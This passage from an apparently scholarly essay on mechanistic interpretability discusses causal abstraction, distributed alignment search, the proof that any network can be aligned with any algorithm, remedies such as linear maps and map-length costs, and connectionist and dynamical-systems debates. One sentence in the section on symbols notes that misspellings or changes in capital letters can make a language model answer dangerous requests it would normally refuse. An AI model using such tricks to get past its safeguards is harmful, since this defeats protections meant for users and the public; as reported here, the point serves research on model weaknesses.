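The output is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. We might guess that h₁ stands for p and h₂ for q. To test the guess, we take p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source. If h₁ stood for p, setting it to its source value should change the output to "true". But h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the output is still "false".

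The guess fails because the numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. The hidden layer contains p and q on axes tilted by that angle, and rotating the axes back recovers them:

- p = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂
- q = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

If we swap the value of the rotated variable that represents p and rotate back, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ becomes 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the output is "true", as the algorithm predicts. The network had separate variables for p and q, but neither variable was a single unit.

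The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks in general encode information in linear subspaces (directions, or flat sets of directions, in the space of activations). If so, rotations should be enough to find an algorithm's variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite studies that used linear methods to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and syntax in networks, mostly language models. They also cite a counterexample in which small networks trained to repeat sequences encoded each symbol as a direction and its position as the size of the activation along that direction, so no rotation separates symbol from position.

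They know of no comparable case of a causal variable in a large pretrained language model. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) consider the evidence for non-linear encoding in networks strong. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also worry that a theory limited to linear translations could miss real structure. But some limit on translations seems necessary, because Sutter and colleagues prove that unrestricted translations can map any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions.

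### Distributed alignment search

Nobody can try every possible alignment. Geiger, Wu and colleagues estimate that an exhaustive search over groups of units in one layer of a language model would take about 10⁵⁸ seconds. Their method, distributed alignment search, instead uses gradient descent to find a rotation, and took about 18 minutes on the same problem.

1. The investigator writes a candidate algorithm as a causal model, picks a layer of the network, and decides how many dimensions of that layer to assign to each variable.
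2. The algorithm supplies examples of interchange interventions. Each example contains a base input, one or more source inputs, the variables to swap, and the output that the algorithm gives after the swap.
3. For each example, a computer runs the network on all the inputs and multiplies the layer's activations by a rotation matrix. It replaces the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotates the result back, and finishes the forward pass.
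4. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to bring the network's outputs closer to the algorithm's. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the proportion of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the score only measures how often the ordinary outputs match. A later paper, *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), extends the search to also learn how many dimensions each variable needs, and applies it to the language model Alpaca.

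Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested the method on a network that had learned hierarchical equality from examples. Each object was a random list of numbers, and the trained network was perfectly accurate even on objects it had not seen. The table gives the best scores at the first layer, and chance is about 50 per cent.

| Variables in the candidate algorithm | Alignment | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | Groups of units, by direct search | 60% |
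| Whether each pair matches | Units closest to the learned rotation | 73% |
| Whether each pair matches | Rotation | 100% |
| Whether the first pair matches | Rotation | 99% |
| Identity of the first object | Rotation | 52% |

Rotating the layer revealed structure that the tested groupings of units had missed. These figures don't prove that every possible grouping would fail, because the direct search covered only blocks of neighbouring units and missed the alignment that scored 73 per cent. The perfect score is the best of three runs, measured on the same examples used to fit the rotation.

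The last two rows compare the circuit with other algorithms that solve the task. An algorithm that stores only whether the first pair matches, and does the rest in one step, scores almost as well. The two scores are consistent because this algorithm is a less detailed version of the same procedure. An algorithm that stores the first object's identity and makes all comparisons later scores barely above chance, although its outputs are always correct.

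A flexible search might also create the behaviour it is supposed to find. To check this, Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the method to untrained networks with random weights. In small networks, the search could not raise the score above chance. The score rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a large random layer gives the search more to exploit. A high score is therefore better evidence when the layer is small and the same search fails on an untrained network of the same size.

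### What a successful alignment establishes

A perfect score on a suitable test is good evidence for the first of the four claims, that an algorithmic description exists. The network's outputs match the algorithm's, even when someone changes the intermediate values. The algorithm therefore predicts the results of experiments on the network's internals, at least for the kinds of inputs tested.

The meaning of the aligned variables is less clear. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also studied BERT, an early language model, on a task where the answer depends on whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". They found a perfect alignment with an algorithm that has a variable for this relation. But they could also split the aligned subspace almost perfectly into parts that encoded the identities of the two words. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the perfect alignment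 did not show that the network had already computed the relation. The same check on the equality network scored only 51 per cent, which suggests that this network had computed whether the pair matched and no longer stored the objects separately in that subspace.

The score does not measure how compact the explanation is, because the alignment map also adds length. A full rotation of 512 dimensions contains about 260,000 numbers. Geiger, Wu and colleagues calculate that rotating all of BERT's word positions together in one layer would take 15.4 billion numbers, over a hundred times the number of weights in BERT. An investigator can store only the directions that matter, which takes roughly 1,000 numbers for two dimensions out of 512. Even so, a three-gate circuit is much longer to describe with its alignment map than without it, and the description still omits how the earlier layers compute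 the variables.

The search can also only test an algorithm that someone has already thought of. Coming up with the three-gate circuit for hierarchical equality is easy, but doing the same for most of what a language model does is much harder. A low score may mean that the network uses a different algorithm, or that the right variables are in another layer or need a non-linear translation.

Even a perfect match may not seem enough for implementation if the translation is strange. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit with two internal variables: D₁, which records whether the first pair matches, and D₂, which computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. Nothing in this circuit compares the second pair separately. Yet XNOR(D₁, D₂) always equals B₂, so a reversible translation turns the second circuit into the original one. The interventions become awkward, though,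 because setting B₁ to 1 requires an experimenter to fix D₁ at 1 and also rebuild D₂ so that it depends only on the third and fourth inputs.

Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to say that the second circuit implements the first, since the translation gives complete control over the variables. They do not think every such implementation is a good explanation. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, we would expect the child to solve it with up and down arrows too, provided the child can tell them apart. An alignment supports this kind of prediction only if new inputs also produce the right values of its variables. They think this is more likely when the variables are native to how the system works than when they exist only under a contrived translation.

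## The proof that any network can be mapped to any algorithm

If an investigator may use any reversible translation, almost every network implements almost every algorithm. Philosophers faced an earlier version of this problem when they asked what makes a physical object a computer.

### Rocks, walls and Chalmers's reply

On an early view, which Geiger, Harding and Icard trace to Hilary Putnam in 1967, an object runs a program if its states match the program's states and follow one another in the right order. Putnam argued in 1988 that such accounts count far too many objects as running programs, and John Searle made a similar argument about a wall in 1992. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock lying in the sun gets slightly warmer every second, so it passes through new physical states r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock has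 run the program on this view. Philosophers call these triviality arguments because, if they succeed, it is trivially true that any object runs any program.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the matching was too loose. A program determines what would happen even from states that never came up, and the definitions of A and B don't cover those states. The matching also treats each state of the rock as a single unit. Chalmers required program states to have several components, each matched to a separate part of the object, with the same causal relations among the parts as among the components.

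Causal abstraction meets both of Chalmers's demands. It gives each of the algorithm's variables its own group of units or translated coordinates, and it uses interventions to test what would have happened if the variables had taken different values. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that meeting these demands still doesn't rule out trivial mappings if the translation can take any form. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider this an even stronger triviality argument than the older ones.

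### The theorem and why it holds

The theorem makes five assumptions about the network and the task:

1. Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that would make the rest of the network produce it.
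4. The network is deep and wide enough for the algorithm to fit. It has a unit for every variable, in the right order, and at least one spare unit in each layer.
5. The network solves the task correctly for every input.

Given these assumptions, every algorithm for the task has a reversible alignment map under which the network passes every interchange intervention.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption, if we ignore rounding. In other networks, a ReLU can break that assumption because it turns all negative numbers into zero. The third can fail in language models whose last layer has too few dimensions to make every word the top choice, but this seems rare in practice.

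A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose a network solves the hierarchical equality task for inputs of 0s and 1s, and one of its hidden layers has three units and a different state for each of the sixteen inputs. We want to show that the network implements the three-gate circuit, in which B₁ is true when the first pair matches and B₂ is true when the second pair does. We number the inputs from 0 to 15 by reading each as a binary number, so (1, 0, 1, 1) is 11. The alignment map rewrites each input's hidden state as three copies of the input's number, so the state for input 11 becomes (11, 11, 11). The first coordinate stands for B₁, the second for B₂, and the third is unused. To read off B₂, we take the number in the second coordinate and check whether the second pair of that input matches.

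Now we take 11 as the base and 1 as the source, and swap B₂. The coordinates become (11, 1, 11). No input produces this combination, so we can choose which hidden state the map turns it back into. The circuit predicts "alike", because neither the first pair of input 11 nor the second pair of input 1 matches. So we choose an unused hidden state that makes the rest of the network output "alike". The third assumption guarantees that there is one.

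The three coordinates have 4,096 possible combinations, but inputs produce only sixteen of them. We deal with the other 4,080 in the same way, and the network then agrees with the circuit after every swap. To match a different algorithm, we would fill in different answers.

The full proof repeats this layer by layer and allows infinitely many inputs. It relies on there being more real numbers than items on any list. A single coordinate can therefore hold a different number for every input, and there are always unused hidden states left.

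In this construction, the network only has to keep the inputs distinct and be able to produce each output. The map supplies everything else, including the algorithm's answers. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as extreme overfitting. Their theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from examples.

### Searching for the maps in practice

To test what a search could find in practice, Sutter and colleagues ran distributed alignment search with three kinds of map. The simplest assigned units directly to variables. The linear maps were rotations, sometimes combined with a reflection. The most flexible maps were reversible neural networks with up to ten layers. All scores are interchange intervention accuracy on examples not used in the search.

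The first test network had three hidden layers of 16 units and had learned hierarchical equality for objects made of random numbers. With linear maps, the score for the three-gate circuit fell substantially at the third layer, which suggests that the two comparisons are no longer easy to separate there. With non-linear maps, the score was nearly perfect at every layer. Networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, still scored over 80 per cent with the most complex map, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

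The algorithm that stores the first object and makes all the comparisons later stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, even on trained networks. The theorem implies that a suitable map exists, so the researchers investigated why the maps failed. When trained on 1.28 million examples, the map did not exceed 55 per cent even on those examples, but when trained on only 1,000, it fitted over 99 per cent of them.

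The network retained information about the first object. In ten trials of 1.28 million random inputs, no two inputs had the same hidden state, though some states were extremely close. At the third layer, the closest states from inputs that agreed on both comparisons were about 0.0003 apart on average, while the closest from inputs that disagreed on at least one were about 0.015 apart. The information was probably there, but in differences too small for a map of this size to detect. The low score therefore reflects the limits of what the search could learn and doesn't contradict the theorem.

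The researchers also tested Pythia, a family of language models with public copies from many stages of training. They used four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was indirect object identification, in which a text introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and then begins a sentence in which Kristi gives something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm outputs the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA.

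Only the two larger models learned the task, yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of all four sizes. The alignment was perfect for models with random weights and somewhat worse for the two small models after training. The largest model began to master the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly along with the model's accuracy.

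Many of these networks violate the theorem's fifth assumption, that the network solves the task. Networks with random weights don't solve it, and neither did the two small Pythia models. The proof needs this assumption for runs without a swap, in which the network has to give the right answer unaided. When the base and the source are different inputs, the map can make the network produce whichever output the algorithm predicts, so a network can score perfectly on swaps even if it fails the task on its own.

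In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use a known algorithm. The input contained three pairs of objects. If p, q and r stand for whether each pair matches, the correct output is "(p and q) or (q and r)", which is logically the same as "q and (p or r)". One network learned to store the values of "p and q" and "q and r" in its second layer. From that layer on, this algorithm scored 100 per cent with linear maps, while a rival algorithm that stores q and "p or r" scored about 75. With non-linear maps the difference almost disappeared. When the researchers trained a network to use the rival algorithm instead, the rival scored 100 per cent with linear maps and the first algorithm about 65, but both scored 100 per cent with non-linear maps. A perfect score from a sufficiently flexible map is therefore no evidence about which of the two algorithms a network uses.

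### Many explanations of one small network

Simple maps can also leave the choice of algorithm open. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check almost every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, p and q, is 1. Of the many possible algorithms for XOR, one works out "p or q" and "p and q" and checks that only the former is true. Another works out "p but not q" and "q but not p" and checks whether either is true. The researchers found 56 formulas for XOR that were at most three steps deep.

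In one search, they took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units whose activations, divided into ranges that stand for 0 and 1, passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm. In the other search, they deleted units and connections from the network, kept every remaining piece that still computed XOR by itself, and looked for logic gates that fitted the units in each piece. This gave 85 pieces with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

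Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms and from 38 to 910,000 in the other search. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working pieces in its last few layers alone.

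These totals overstate the disagreement about algorithms, because they count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. A piece that computes XOR when everything else is deleted may also play little part when the whole network runs. But the totals don't affect the basic finding that two different algorithms fitted one network perfectly, using maps that only divided activations into ranges.

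Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Similarly, several explanations of a network may work equally well for predicting and controlling it, but finding out which steps the network actually takes requires a stricter test.

### Allowing only linear maps

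The obvious reply to the theorem is to restrict which maps are allowed, and the experiments give some support for allowing only linear ones. Linear maps succeeded on Pythia only after training, and they identified the built-in algorithm in the networks with three pairs. Linear maps also fit the way networks work, since each layer begins with a matrix multiplication and later layers can therefore easily use information that a linear map can extract.

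Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that these results favour linear maps but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had partly learned the task. An investigator who allows only linear maps also makes an assumption about how networks encode information, a question that alignment experiments might have settled.

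It is unclear how much real structure a restriction to linear maps would miss. Language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Sutter and colleagues count this as evidence of non-linear encoding, but Geiger, Harding and Icard treat it as a linear feature with more than one dimension, because a linear map can still isolate the plane that contains the circle.

Whether a map is linear also depends on which variables the investigator chooses. Geiger, Harding and Icard's second circuit, M*, stores only D₁ (whether the first pair matches) and D₂ (the final answer). Recovering B₂ from them takes XNOR(D₁, D₂), which is not linear because no weighted sum is 1 whenever D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 whenever they differ. Requiring linear maps therefore rules out M* as an implementation of the three-gate circuit, as many people would want.

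The same reasoning can lead researchers to mistake a linear encoding for a non-linear one. In a language model trained on moves in the board game Othello, researchers first found a non-linear encoding of the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found a linear one by asking whether each piece belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. A piece's colour follows from whether it belongs to that player and whose turn it is, much as B₂ follows from D₁ and D₂.

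Another restriction is on how much a map can magnify differences. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network's representations through linear maps that never increase the distance between two states. This would stop a map from enlarging a difference of 0.0003 until it looked like a stored variable. The paper notes that a network and an algorithm can still have more than one valid alignment.

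### Charging for the map

An investigator could allow complicated maps but count their length as part of the explanation. In the proof's small case, the map needs 4,080 arbitrary entries to support a circuit with three gates. In the equality experiments, the non-linear map had ten layers, while the network it translated had three. An explanation isn't compact if its map is bigger than the network it explains, however short the algorithm is.

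Researchers have had this argument before about probes, which are small models trained to predict some property from a network's activations. A powerful probe can memorise the answers or compute them itself. To address this, researchers proposed remedies such as testing how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and measuring its description length. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate was never resolved, and alignment maps have revived it.

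The main difficulty is deciding how much to penalize a map for its complexity. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a method that breaks a network's weights into components and looks for short descriptions of the ones that matter in each forward pass. The paper acknowledges that the length of these descriptions is only a proxy for the length of the computation itself, and that a principled general measure of how simple a component's computation is still doesn't exist. Gauderis and colleagues think that the complexity of an explanation depends partly on the interpreter's goals, prior beliefs and computing power. These disagreements matter when two maps are similar in size, but much less when one is a rotation and the other is a table of arbitrary answers.

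Counting length doesn't exclude M*, because its map adds only one gate. Length may not settle the choice between the explanations of the XOR network either. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation because it has one more unit than another. They report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

### Demanding success on new inputs

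A map that has only memorized answers should fail on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues tested this with the largest Pythia model by fitting the map on one set of names and scoring it on a completely different set. Alignment with the random network was no longer perfect. For the trained network, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. This is the clearest sign in their results that training had put something in the network that did not come from the map.

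The test is less effective on the equality task. The objects in that task are random numbers, so the scoring examples were already new, and the map still scored over 80 per cent on a random network. This is probably because the map, itself a neural network, learned to compare objects. An algorithm inside the map generalises just as well as one inside the network, so an investigator has to measure the map's length as well as test it on new inputs.

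Geiger, Harding and Icard make generalisation central to their direct reply to the theorem. They point out that Sutter and colleagues found some of the necessary maps very hard to learn, though their argument does not depend on this difficulty, which arose only for the algorithm that stayed near 50 per cent. They treat the theorem's many alignments as they treat M*. They count each one as an implementation, because it gives an experimenter control over the network, but not necessarily as a good explanation.

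Their argument about control is weak for maps like the one in the proof. To make the network follow the circuit, an experimenter first works out the circuit's answer and then puts the network into a state that produces it. Anyone could control any network this way after finding one state for each output, without learning anything about how the network normally gets from input to output.

Their argument about explanation is stronger. Investigators see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do in other cases or after more training, so a good explanation has to predict behaviour beyond the inputs used to find it. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who studied tasks such as deciding whether a price lies between two numbers. The researchers located variables with linear maps, and these variables helped predict whether a model would still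 answer correctly when the question changed, for example to a different currency.

### Requiring parts that the system itself uses

Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer variables that are native to the system. This preference explains why M* seems to use a different method from the three-gate circuit, even though a short map turns one into the other. If the task changes from faces to arrows, only the gate that compares the second pair has to change in the three-gate circuit. M* has no such gate, so an M* that works for faces is not guaranteed to work for arrows.

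The requirement is plausible but hard to apply. Geiger, Harding and Icard's only test for a native variable is whether it supports predictions about new cases. They suggest that the right maps may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks, and that finding them will require knowing more about how a system learns.

### Judging by what a network learns quickly

Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, proposes a definition that needs no alignment map. Under this "learning aptitude" definition, whether a network implements an algorithm depends on how quickly it learns other tasks. Suppose a network has learned to turn 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. It might double the input and then add two (2x + 2), add one and then double (2(x + 1)), or have memorised the four answers. The table shows how many numbers in each procedure would have to change for the network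 to learn a new task.

| Original procedure | Changes to learn 4x + 2 | Changes to learn 4x + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x + 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2(x + 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Four memorised answers | 4 | 4 |

A network that uses 2x + 2 should therefore learn 4x + 2 faster, and one that uses 2(x + 1) should learn 4x + 4 faster. Morrison trained two small networks with the same design but different starting weights, then retrained each on six new tasks. One network was faster at learning tasks like 4x + 4, and the other was faster at learning tasks like 4x + 2. Morrison concludes that the first does not implement 2x + 2 but might implement 2(x + 1), and that the second does not implement 2(x + 1) but might implement 2x + 2. Since the two networks had opposite strengths, the difference can't be due only to one kind of task being easier.

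The definition would probably also distinguish M* from the three-gate circuit. A network that already computes B₂ should quickly learn to report whether the second pair matches, while one built like M* would first have to combine D₁ and D₂.

Morrison acknowledges the drawback that the algorithm then depends on the learning rule and the training data as well as on the finished network. Two people could retrain identical copies of a network by different rules and reach different conclusions about what the original was computing. The definition also doesn't describe the steps in a particular forward pass, so it cannot show that an explanation is faithful to them. Learning speed may be more useful as extra evidence for choosing between algorithms that fit equally well. That evidence is thin so far, because the published illustration compares only two networks on very simple arithmetic.

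### The joint cost of algorithm and map

The theorem makes the first of the four claims, that an algorithmic description exists, almost free. A sufficiently large network that keeps its inputs distinct and solves a task has a perfect alignment with every algorithm for that task that fits inside it. The claim that the description is compact therefore has to cover the map too:

total cost = length of the algorithm + length of the map.

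The combined length of the algorithm and the map has to be much shorter than the list of weights they replace, for a stated accuracy and range of inputs. If the map's length didn't count, anyone could pair a short algorithm with an enormous map and call the result an explanation.

This changes what alignment experiments can reveal about training. The rule for choosing between Juana and Kristi was equally short at every stage of the largest Pythia model's training, and Sutter and colleagues could find a nearly perfect map at every stage. Only the size of the required map changed. A map needed eight layers to work at every stage, but one or two were enough later in training, and a linear map was almost enough by the end. On this evidence, training made the rule much easier to read from the network.

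The existence of several explanations weakens the hope of finding a single true one more than it weakens the claim that a compact one exists. If two different algorithms both have short maps to the network, either one gives a shorter account of the behaviour than the network's arithmetic does. But each of these alignments concerns a single behaviour. A short description of how a language model picks between two names doesn't show how long a description of everything else the same weights do would have to be.

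## Continuous dynamics as a rival to algorithms

The algorithms in the previous sections work with distinct values, such as whether two objects match or which of two names comes first. A network's activations, by contrast, are numbers that can change by small amounts. In the 1980s and 1990s, some researchers concluded that an exact description of a network must describe how these numbers change, and that a description in terms of steps over symbols is only approximate. If they were right, an algorithm found for a network may be useful, but it won't describe exactly what the network does.

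### Smolensky's approximate rules

Connectionism is the project of explaining the mind with networks of simple units. Its older rival explained the mind with programs that manipulate symbols. A symbol in this sense is a token such as "coffee", which stands for a concept and which a program can copy, move and compare without examining its parts. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, put forward three hypotheses about skilled, unreflective thinking:

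- The state of the system at any moment is a list of numbers, one for each unit. A differential equation determines how the list changes, and the weights in the equation contain the system's knowledge.
- A concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns.
- A complete, formal and precise description is generally workable only at the level of the units. A description in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or inaccurate.

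Coffee illustrates the second hypothesis. Suppose a network represents a cup of coffee by activating units for features such as "hot liquid", "burnt odor" and "brown liquid touching porcelain". Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup leaves a pattern for coffee that still includes the porcelain feature. Subtracting an empty can from a can of coffee would leave a different pattern. These patterns are similar enough for the network to treat them alike, whereas a symbolic program would use the same token for coffee every time.

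Smolensky's main example of an approximate rule is a network that answers questions about a simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. Some units represent whether each quantity has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Others represent combinations of changes that the laws of physics allow. The units recompute their values hundreds of times before the network settles on an answer. No single part of the network contains Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance. But the network always gives the answer the law requires if the question is well posed and there is unlimited time.

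The law stops describing the network when these conditions fail. If the network is given contradictory information, it settles on a state that satisfies as many constraints as it can. A program that reasoned strictly from Ohm's law might derive anything from a contradiction. Smolensky compares the network to a quantum system that appears to obey Newton's laws in the right conditions.

The example shows clearly what it means for a rule to hold only approximately. But the designers built the network's knowledge of circuits into it, so the example isn't evidence about what training produces. We can also describe briefly how the network works, as a search for the state with the highest "harmony", a score for how well a state fits the constraints. However, this description is short only if we leave out the network's knowledge, because the formula for harmony contains the strength of every constraint.

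Smolensky makes an exception for consciously following rules. A network that understood language could store instructions as patterns of activity, then recall and carry them out one at a time. It would then be running a "virtual machine", a machine simulated by another machine, and a symbolic program could describe this virtual machine with reasonable precision. Today's language models do something similar when they write out their reasoning in steps and read it back. So even on Smolensky's account, a procedure may describe part of what a network does fairly accurately.

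### Whether networks merely implement symbolic programs

Fodor and Pylyshyn, connectionism's best-known critics, argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that thought is systematic. For example, someone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A system that builds sentences from reusable symbols has this property automatically, but a network may not. They concluded that the mind works on symbols, so a symbolic program could explain thought, and networks might at most describe the neural structures that implement it.

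Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that finding a network in the brain would not settle the matter, because neurons could form a network while the states that represent the world followed symbolic rules. Connectionists agreed that this was possible, since networks can implement any digital computer. Smolensky answered that "mere implementation" requires a symbolic program that describes the behaviour exactly and completely, and that under the third hypothesis no such program exists. He accepted that finding one would be a defeat. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about how accurate the symbolic description is, and less about which machine runs it.

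The psychologist Donald Broadbent had raised a similar objection a few years earlier. He granted that memories are probably spread over many units but assigned this to Marr's level of physical implementation, where he thought psychological evidence was irrelevant. Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, replied that he had skipped the algorithmic level. Methods that give the same answers can differ in speed, errors and memory load, and psychologists study these differences. They argued that their network model was therefore a rival account of the algorithm, not a lower-level version of someone else's.

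Rumelhart and McClelland also answered colleagues who compared a network to assembly code, the low-level instructions that a processor runs, and asked why anyone would describe the mind that way when a high-level language such as Pascal would be simpler. They replied that a Pascal program matches its assembly code exactly only because a compiler produced the assembly code from the program. If someone writes directly in assembly code, there may be no equivalent Pascal program of the usual kind. Unlike a trained network, which nobody compiles from anything, Poole and Mackworth's small network resembles compiled code, since they chose its weights to fit a formula.

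This reply removes a reason for expecting an exact high-level description, but it doesn't show that none exists. A Pascal program could always imitate assembly code exactly, one instruction at a time, but it would be at least as long as the original. The missing compiler therefore casts doubt only on descriptions that are both exact and compact. Rumelhart and McClelland themselves accept that approximate high-level descriptions are often useful.

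Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity has since lost much of its force. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) report in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that about 67 per cent of the sentences written by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that did not appear in its training data. Later models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that networks now show the abilities that people once took as evidence for symbols in the mind.

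Griffiths and colleagues propose that symbolic systems and neural networks offer explanations at different levels of Marr's framework. Symbolic systems such as grammar and logic describe the problem that people and networks solve, while networks better explain how they solve it. This fits the remaining failures, such as when a misspelling or a change in capital letters leads a model to answer a dangerous request it would normally refuse. Griffiths and colleagues say that networks might simply implement traditional symbolic systems, or might be so different that the notion of symbols is no help, and they expect the truth to lie somewhere in between. Behaviour alone can't establish the proposed division, and finding where the truth lies requires looking inside the networks.

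### The Watt governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder went further than Smolensky and argued that cognition may not be computation at all. His example was the Watt governor, an eighteenth-century device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged, weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close a valve, which reduces the steam and slows the engine. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and open the valve.

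Van Gelder contrasted this device with an imaginary governor that works by computation:

1. Measure the engine's speed.
2. Compare it with the desired speed, and return to the first step if they are equal.
3. Measure the steam pressure and calculate how much it should change.
4. Calculate the necessary adjustment to the valve.
5. Make the adjustment and start again.

The real governor has no such sequence. If θ is the angle between an arm and the vertical, Ω the speed of the spindle, l the length of the arm, g the acceleration due to gravity and r a constant for friction, the angle obeys

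θ″ = Ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′.

Here θ′ is how fast the angle changes and θ″ is how fast θ′ changes. The first term swings the arm outwards, the second pulls it down and the third damps its motion. At a constant speed, the arm comes to rest where cos θ = g/(lΩ²). With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 38 degrees at 5 radians per second and 57 degrees at 6. But the speed doesn't stay constant while the arm settles, because the arm moves the valve, which changes the speed. The angle and the speed continuously affect each other, so there is no point at which the device stops measuring and starts calculating.

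Van Gelder suggested that minds might resemble this governor more than they resemble a digital computer. Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, objects that this contrast depends on an unusually narrow meaning of "computation". Van Gelder used the word for the manipulation of symbols, whereas connectionists consider their networks to be computers of another kind. Eliasmith prefers Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski's definition of a computer as a physical device whose states cause further states. This definition avoids van Gelder's narrowness but is too broad. A rock warming in the sun would qualify, so we learn almost nothing about the governor by calling it a computer in this sense.

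A better objection, which the philosopher William Bechtel argued in 1998, is that the arm's angle represents the engine's speed. The angle meets the three conditions for representation that Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from Harding. It carries information about the speed, the valve uses that information, and the angle can misrepresent the speed, since holding the arms up by hand would make the valve slow an engine that was already slow. Van Gelder denied that the angle represents the speed, partly because the two affect each other continuously and match only when both have settled. But a thermometer represents the temperature even though it also lags behind changes in the weather.

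Eliasmith points out that van Gelder allowed representations in dynamical models of the mind, for instance as paths through the space of states, even though he had said that representation and computation usually come together. Van Gelder's example of a successful dynamical theory was a model of how people decide whether to eat, and the researchers who developed it called it computational.

The governor does show that a device can do a job without separate steps in a fixed order, even when a sequence of steps could do the same job. Eliasmith notes that connectionists had been saying this for years. In *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, a reply to a later paper by van Gelder, Mitchell argues that a full account of cognition needs both kinds of theory. He sees the task as understanding how information-processing structures can emerge in a complex dynamical system. Researchers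 can study this directly in trained networks.

### State space, fixed points and line attractors

A network's state space has one axis for each number in its state. A state of two activations is a point on a plane, and a state of 1,000 activations is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. As the activations change, the point traces a path. A dynamical explanation describes where the point comes to rest, which directions it moves in easily, and how inputs push it.

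This kind of analysis suits recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. At every step, the network uses the same weights to compute its new state from the old state and the current input. A fixed point is a state that the network leaves unchanged when the input is absent or constant. It is stable if nearby states move towards it.

A recurrent network with a single unit can already store a memory. Let its state be h and its input x, and let it update by the rule

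new h = tanh(2h + x),

where tanh is a nonlinear function that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. With no input, the network has three fixed points, at 0 and at about 0.96 and −0.96. The outer two are stable, because each step shrinks a small displacement from them to about a sixth of its size. The middle one is unstable, because each step roughly doubles a small displacement. The network therefore ends up near 0.96 or −0.96 and stays there, so it stores one bit. The table shows what happens when it starts at 0.96 and receives negative inputs, followed by none.

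| Inputs | Next three states | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.80, −0.92, −0.95 | −0.96 |
| −1 | 0.72, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.96 |
| −1, −1 | 0.72, 0.42, 0.69 | 0.96 |
| −1, −1, −1 | 0.72, 0.42, −0.16 | −0.96 |

The rule "remember the sign of the last input" is correct for strong inputs and wrong for weak ones, which change the memory only if several arrive close together. This illustrates Smolensky's point, because the rule is a good approximation in some conditions and the equation predicts when it will fail.

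A line attractor is a row of fixed points that form a line and draw in the states around them. The state can rest anywhere along the line, so the network can remember a quantity as well as a choice between alternatives. In the simplest case, two units a and b update as follows, before adding any input:

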